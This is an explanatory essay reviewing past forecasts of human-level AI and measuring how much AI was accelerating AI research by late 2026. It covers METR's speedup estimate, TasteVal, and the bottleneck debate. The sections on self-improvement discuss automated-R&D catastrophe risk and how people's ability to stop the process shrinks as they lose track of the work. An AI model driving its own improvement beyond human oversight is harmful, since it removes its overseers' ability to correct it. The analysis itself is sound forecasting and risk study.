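The median can be worked out. Legg later described the distribution as log-normal, a curve that rises quickly to a peak and has a long tail of later dates. It has two parameters, μ and σ, and counting in years from the start of 2010:

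- peak = e^(μ − σ²) = 15 years
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18 years

Dividing the second line by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is e^μ, or about 16.9 years, which falls in December 2026. He gave only whole years, so this date could easily be off by a year, but his 2009 beliefs implied about an even chance that human-level AI would exist by now.

Legg thought that computing power was unlikely to hold AI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by the finding in neuroscience that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some AI programs, by comparing the reward it expected with the reward it received. He took this as a hint that a general AI should include such learning. He considered the cortex the hard part and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to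 help, but guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years.

Language models fit that guess fairly well, since by 2019 they had begun to learn general patterns from huge amounts of text. The methods he listed, such as deep belief networks, have mostly fallen out of use. His hardware forecast was also close. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The fastest that year reached a little under half of that, and a machine passed the mark in 2022. At the end of 2011 he added that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had learned. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, came more than two years after that deadline, in 2022, and did not process sound.

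In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had made such a reasonable estimate so early. Legg said he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could use both increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. During the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This account fits what happened remarkably well, but Legg gave it after the event. In his 2009 post, he wrote at length about computing power and the brain but did not mention the growth of data.

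In the comments on that post, Shulman questioned the narrow range. He wrote that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90% confident. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked mostly gave similar dates, though he admitted the sample was probably biased. Legg seems to have widened his range afterward, because in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

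After co-founding DeepMind, Legg kept to his forecast of 2028. He told Patel there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of mental tasks people typically can. He would give a candidate machine a very broad set of tests, then invite people to look for an ordinary mental task it still fails. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls this level "minimal AGI". He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later.

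Keeping the same date for so long amounts to a small change of mind. A forecaster who started with Legg's 2009 distribution and had since learned only that human-level AI had not arrived would now have a median of mid-2031. Staying at 2028 requires evidence that progress was faster than expected, and the success of language models is good evidence of that.

Legg's forecast is still open. His cofounder at DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, puts AGI two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). An arrival in 2028 or 2029 would be well inside Legg's range. Legg has joked that someone will tell him in 2029 that he was wrong, when all he said was 50%. At those odds, a miss in 2028 would prove little, and the outer limit of 2036 is a much better test.

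### What other researchers expected in 2009

A survey from the same year shows how unusual Legg's confidence was. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked when AI would reach four milestones, and for dates at several levels of confidence. These are the median answers:

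| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2025 | 2045 | 2100 |

The respondents' dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of a machine passing a Turing test were 55 years apart, while Legg's 90% range for human-level AI spanned 18 years. The respondents also disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. Some thought a machine might do brilliant science before it could pass for a person, because imitating human quirks is a separate and perhaps harder task.

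So far the 50% dates look too late, although people who attend such a conference have usually bet their careers on general AI and might be expected to give dates that are too early. Language models could do most third-grade schoolwork by 2023, seven years ahead of the median, and in 2025 they passed a five-minute Turing test, though not yet one as demanding as Kurzweil's bet. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is certainly of prize-winning quality, even if, as VentureBeat stresses, people still guide such research. Only the date for superhuman intelligence is fully open. The late dates are not exactly wrong, because a 50% date allows for an earlier arrival, but few respondents can have expected the mathematics this soon.

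Their predictions about funding were less accurate. The survey asked how an extra $100 billion would change the dates (some copies of the form said $1 billion by mistake), and the typical answer moved by only a few years. Respondents doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Most favored designs that combine many methods, as Goertzel's did. Since then, investors have put far more than $100 billion into AI, most of it into a single approach, and this has produced the fastest progress in the field's history.

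## How far AI had come in improving itself by the end of 2026

Part of that progress came from AI itself. By 2026 the leading companies were using their models to develop better ones, an early version of the loop that Good described. If this feedback grows, human-level AI and whatever follows it could arrive much earlier than past trends suggest, but if it fades, the predicted dates that have not yet passed will depend on progress without it.

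### From a tool to a closed loop

To improve an AI, researchers choose a problem, design experiments, write the code, run it and interpret the results. AI can take over these jobs one at a time, which gives a rough scale:

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers questions and completes lines of code | Nearly everything | Reached years ago |
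| Coder | Writes most of the code | Decide what to try, and check the work | Reached at Anthropic |
| Experimenter | Designs experiments on a given problem and interprets them | Choose the problems | Reached in tests with quick feedback |
| Independent researcher | Chooses problems and finds important new methods | Set the overall aims | Not reached |
| Closed loop | Develops its own successors | Nothing essential | Not reached |

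Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

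It is harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argued that researchers' output must still have more than doubled if the new code was as good as the old. If, for example, research output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else researchers do, then eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If the real increase in code is only fourfold because the extra lines are padded, output doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

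Asking staff has not settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also criticized Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned Anthropic's later figure of a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, that figure would mean that AI helped as much as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the computer. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

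### METR's estimate of a twofold speedup

METR then studied the company from the inside from August 12 to October 29, 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

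METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
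| Other reasonable analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, with other evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the other analyses fit the data about equally well, so their wider range is a better guide. Not everyone on the METR team agreed on the overall figure.

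METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This puts Anthropic past the coder stage but well short of the independent researcher stage.

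Outsiders can't check METR's two most important conclusions, the size of the speedup and how much of it came from AI, because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

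The public also learned of the speedup late. In August, Anthropic publicly put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a confidential version of its report gave a central estimate just under 2 but said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

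### Other explanations for the speedup

The published scores have at least one other plausible explanation. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. As nostalgebraist pointed out, OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024 came with the first reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Each company had also sped up only once, so the industry's leading edge had not reached four times its original pace.

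dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suspected a one-time jump with Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR had considered and rejected the idea that there was only a jump, since newer unreleased models continued the faster trend. A jump plus a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out.

Benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI warned that its finding of faster progress since 2024 may not apply to tasks whose results are hard to verify. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The case for a real speedup at Anthropic is therefore fairly strong, but the public evidence that AI caused most of it is weak. METR may well have seen better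 evidence.

### Why a twofold speedup needs much faster researchers

If METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from the overall pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because they find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms supplied two thirds of the earlier progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
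2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. With no extra computing, finding algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes 2.5², or about 6 times as much work. Her range gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup keeps rising. She guesses that it is now around 10.

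In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average answer was about 12 times. Cotra thought this matched her figure surprisingly well. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and her calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counts for two thirds of the second step instead of half, the result of that step falls from 6 to 4.

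The calculation shows why a large gain in researchers' productivity may speed up progress by much less. Under Cotra's assumption, a company whose researchers work three times as fast, but have the same computing power for experiments, would find better algorithms only 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Experiments take time and expensive chips, so it matters a lot whether AI can choose good ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the "Coder", writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the Researcher then proposes the next experiment. The Coder is the same model in every trial, so a Researcher gains no advantage from being better at coding.

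The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two of them attempt each task with the same Coder and budget. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard, then tested 20 models, with six runs per task.

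Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, which is roughly like needing 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over people could be small. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

The paper reports that the efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every fourteen months before that. At the new rate, efficiency would increase sixteenfold in a year, and AI already reaches an expert's result much faster than it did a year ago. But the best models' scores for the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so AI is moving beyond the expert's result at the same pace as before.

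Which trend matters more depends on whether AI research needs more good experiments or better ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks favor AI somewhat, because they give quick feedback and their results are easy to verify. A frontier training run takes weeks, and researchers may not find out for months whether a small experiment pointed in the right direction.

### Choosing problems and finding new methods

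TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, but AI does much worse in tests where it has to find a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as a newly published one they had never seen. In the published technique, which people had invented, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, so another could give a different result.

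A group that included Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, asked an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out two whole research projects. It was given the questions behind two conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' human authors graded the results, and Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing unused. Other experts thought better instructions and checks would fix some of these problems, and newer models are now available.

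The same weakness appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The models found the right broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method is a little unfair to AI, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

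Anthropic tests models' judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with the preferred choice only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's judgment is therefore hard to grade, because even good researchers often disagree about which projects are promising.

### When AI could replace the best researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its members have changed their dates several times since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the date by which there is an even chance of an AI that could replace a company's programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. METR then published its assessment, and five days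 later the AI Futures Project announced a much larger change.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

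They reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027. If they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. Projecting from the staff's own reports of their speedup gives mid-2028, the latest of these dates.

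The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems because the methods all depend heavily on about a year of data from one company. METR's report had the largest influence. The group converted it into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speedup on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). If Anthropic's faster progress comes mostly from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggested, that number is too high and the dates are too early.

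Under the group's own model in August, there was less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The model may have been wrong, but the new measurement may also be too high. Lifland and colleagues mainly looked for faults in the model. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the calculations might contain errors.

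As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the August version of the same model, and the median date for superintelligence also moved earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They used the three-month doubling time, not the much slower trend in final results.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. That month, other researchers warned of an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, disagreed with them, arguing that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would hold the process back.

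Naam had made a similar case in 2014, using the chip maker Intel as an example. Tens of thousands of Intel employees designed better chips on computers that ran on Intel's existing ones. Despite the enormous intelligence and computing power involved, this feedback loop produced the steady progress of Moore's law rather than an explosion.

A bottleneck is a part of the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a research project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half days. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would take five days. AI could reduce the waiting by choosing experiments so well that it needs fewer of them, which is why TasteVal matters so much to the argument.

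Diminishing returns are a separate problem. Suppose an AI's research ability doubles in six months and this makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the next will need nine months and the one after that more than thirteen. If each takes only 1.5 times as much work, the next will need four and a half months and later ones will be shorter still. All the remaining doublings would fit within two years of the start, unless something else stopped them.

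The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism. Cotra's calculation already includes scarce computing and ideas that get harder to find, and she still thinks that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She and Naam would need to compare how fast the difficulty rises, and a twofold speedup over one year is compatible with either case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence against Naam, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. TasteVal's final scores show no acceleration, which is some public evidence for Naam's view.

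Naam's example is also limited because Intel's chips made its engineers' tools faster but never took over the engineers' jobs. An AI that did all of a researcher's work could be copied as many times as the available computers allowed, so the number of researchers would no longer depend on how fast companies can hire people. Computing for experiments would still be scarce. Naam's objection is strongest while people remain essential, as they are now, and what would happen afterward is less certain.

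### How this differs from a seed AI

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 described a seed AI that would read and rewrite its own program. The feedback at AI companies in 2026 works differently on nearly every point:

| | Seed AI, as planned in 2000 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to change | Source code that programmers wrote | Billions of numbers that training has set |
| How it improves | One program rewrites itself | One model helps people build its successor |
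| What people do | Start the process, then step aside | Choose problems, assign computing and check results |
| Pace near the end | Hours or days | A roughly doubled pace of progress over a year |

The difference in the first row explains much of the rest. A language model can edit the software that trains it, but its abilities are stored in numbers that neither it nor anyone else can read like a program. For a substantial new ability, the model usually has to help develop better data or methods, and the company then trains another model for weeks on thousands of chips. The AI Yudkowsky imagined could have tested a change to itself in seconds. Companies can improve a finished model's tools and instructions more quickly, but these changes have produced smaller gains.

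Replacing one model with another also means that the AI doing the work is not the one that improves. A seed AI would benefit from its own discovery at once, whereas Claude writes code for a later Claude, and people decide whether that model is good enough to use. This slows the process and gives people a chance to stop it, although that chance shrinks if they can no longer follow the work.

Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broad sense that each generation of models helps to make the next, and newer models help more. Nobody has shown that this process could sustain an intelligence explosion without people contributing to each improvement.

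### Whether greater-than-human intelligence exists

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The best mathematicians had tried and failed since 1859 to prove this conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

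In October, OpenAI had already posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. No human mathematician could work on so many open problems in so many fields. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

Mathematics suits AI because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. The same generation of models does less well when success is harder to define. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular work of their research group, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65%. Robots are still clumsy at household chores, though this matters less for definitions that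 concern only the intellect.

Present models don't have greater-than-human intelligence in the sense the forecasters meant. Good, Vinge and Bostrom all required superiority across all or nearly all intellectual activities. Computers do outperform every person at some important intellectual tasks, but that has been true since they first beat the world's best chess players.

Whether AI has reached Legg's "minimal AGI" is harder to decide, because a system fails only if testers can find an ordinary mental task that it can't do. Epoch's results suggest that testers can still find one, but few people would score perfectly on Epoch's tests either. A judge who compares AI with an average person could already say that it qualifies, while one who looks for any remaining weakness would say that it doesn't.

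The best argument that Vinge's event has already happened is based on his route through intimate interfaces between people and computers. Alpöge and Claude together achieved something that no mathematician had managed alone. But Alpöge directed a separate system through ordinary software, a much looser connection than Vinge seems to have had in mind. Such connections have so far made people superhuman only in particular kinds of work.

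## What the forecasts had in common and where they differed

No greater-than-human intelligence existed by December 2026, so every forecast whose latest date was 2026 or earlier was too early. Other forecasts from the same period gave later dates and can't be judged yet, though some rest on much the same reasoning.

| Forecast | Main method | Form of date | Years ahead | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
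| Moravec 1991, first general-purpose robots | Hardware trend | 2000–2010 | 9–19 | Too early |
| Vinge 1993 | Hardware trend and judgment | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Open |
| Bostrom 1997 | Hardware trend and neuroscience | A case for arrival by 2033 | Up to 36 | Open |
| Hanson 1998 | Growth trend | Within about a century | Up to 100 | Open |
| Moravec 1998, cheap brain-equivalent hardware | Hardware trend | 2020s | 22–31 | Roughly right |
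| Kurzweil 1999, Turing test | Hardware trend | 2029 | 30 | Open |
| Moravec 1999, human-level machines | Hardware trend | By 2040 | 41 | Open |
| Singularity Institute 2000 | Project plan | Target of 2010 | 10 | Missed |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | Project plan | 2005–2020 | 4–19 | Too early |
| Kurzweil 2005, singularity | Hardware trend | 2045 | 40 | Open |
| Goertzel 2006 | Project plan | Ten years, if people really tried | 10 | Wrong if the count began in 2006 |
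| Legg 2009 | Judgment, informed by trends | 90% range of 2018–2036 | 9–27 | Open |

### Four methods and their errors

The forecasts of computing power had the smallest errors, with some dates too early and others too late. Moravec's 1988 price forecast came true thirteen years ahead of schedule, while graphics cards are three to nine years behind Kurzweil's formula. The dates for household robots, nanotechnology and a seed AI were further off, and all were too early.

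Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest a reason for the difference. They distinguish "grind", which is progress from hard work and money, from insight. The work of thousands of engineers averages out to a fairly steady trend, but nobody can schedule a new idea. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, though they thought its age hinted that a proof was not close. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later, in November 2026.

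Anyone who predicts AI for the year when computers match the brain in computing power has to argue either that AI needs no new insights or that those insights will come in time. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom addressed it, and expected the ideas to come mainly from robotics, brain scans and neuroscience.

Hardware-based forecasts can also be too late. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to train a human-level AI, which Moravec had left out, and got dates centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with anticipating the AI boom but describes those dates as no longer plausible. So relying on hardware trends did not by itself make the early forecasts optimistic.

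Hanson's growth trend is harder to test because it has no mechanism that engineers can observe. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes asking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for example, industry might have begun much later, and Hanson's method would give a different date for the next growth mode. Armstrong and his colleagues found it much harder to imagine a small change that would have broken Moore's law, as long as modern civilization and free markets continued. The test suggests that Hanson's dates depend heavily on historical accidents, though it doesn't refute him.

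Personal judgment has a different weakness, which is slow feedback. Experts learn to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Legg's yearly reviews of his predictions were a partial remedy, since he could check his forecasts about computers and algorithms along the way.

### Always twenty years away

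Platt joked that AI is always thirty years away. In another version, it is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, which is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late for anyone to prove him wrong during his career.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this version on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Only 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. This makes the predictions comparable but discards the ranges. Vinge's window, for example, would become 2017, which has passed, although the window is still open.

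Of the 95 dates, 34 (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. If people had spread their dates evenly over the following fifty years, about 20% would have fallen in that range. This is some evidence of a cluster, but most dates lay outside it, and the predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

The best-known forecasters mostly kept their dates as the time remaining shrank, rather than continually moving them as the joke implies. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999. Moravec's date for humanlike machines moved about two years later over eleven years, and Legg's moved from 2025 to 2028. Yudkowsky's moved earlier, from 2035 to 2008. Kokotajlo's median also moved earlier, from 2029 in early 2022 to 2027 in January 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, so the time remaining fell from seven years to two.

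Forecasts across a whole field can still stay the same number of years ahead as new people join it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it came this century. That is 24 years away, inside the old cluster. But the definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

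A forecaster who always puts AI the same number of years away is not necessarily biased. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after 23 years is 0.97²³, or about 50%, so this person's median is always 23 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed. But a person who still holds such a belief after decades of research has learned nothing about the date from it, which is hard to defend given how visible progress has been lately.

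### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for the arrival of AI. They counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put it 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that expertise added nothing to these predictions.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. It labelled predictions by the method behind the date, and 62 were labelled as relying on "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated these 62 as the predictions made by experts. Experts who gave detailed arguments could therefore be counted as non-experts, and laymen who cited experts could be counted as experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong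 and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then redid the count with proper groups. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also removed duplicates and survey results, which left 65 predictions.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
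| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although the last two medians come from only six people each. After the correction, the dates are still widely scattered, and the cluster remains, at least among futurists and researchers working on general AI. However, the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates no longer holds.

The experts aren't necessarily more accurate, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimated that this makes researchers' dates too early by something on the order of decades. By December 2026, however, 2033 looked a good deal more plausible than 2051, and the optimists may have chosen their field because they correctly expected general AI soon.

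Armstrong and Sotala compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 with the whole collection. The distances to the predicted dates looked similar, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This argument is also flawed, because only short-range predictions can fail quickly. If every year from 1980 to 2009 one person had predicted AI in ten years and another in forty, all the failures by 2012 would be ten-year predictions, even though nobody's habits had changed. AI Impacts therefore compared predictions from before and after 2000. The distances were similar, which supports the suspicion better than the paper's own test did.

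In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions, to predict events in several fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far, and that individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. On four tests of AI, though, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped there, but both groups had expected slower progress.

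### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that some of her colleagues chose their dates because they hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Brooks, who described the talk in a book, wrote that the years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

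In 2007 Kelly, the writer who had interviewed Vinge about time travel, made a new list of singularity predictions. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, states as a law that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In about half of his cases, the singularity would come before the forecaster died if he lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, since few people live that long.

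Kelly's list also misreported some of the forecasts. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his expectations over the whole century and beyond. That figure may come from his earliest date for a supercomputer that matched the brain. The list gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was only the early end of his range. In addition, people who expect the singularity in 150 years rarely publish a date for it, so a search for published dates will undercount them.

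Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the claim were true, a typical thirty-year-old would expect AI in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten, so there would be a strong negative correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted date. In the cleaned data, the correlation was close to zero (−0.017).

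The main forecasters don't fit the stronger claim well either. Yudkowsky was 30 in 2010, his target year, and Bostrom will be 60 in 2033. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and Moravec will turn 92 in 2040. Most of these dates fit Kelly's weaker version, but so would almost any date a young forecaster chose within the next forty years.

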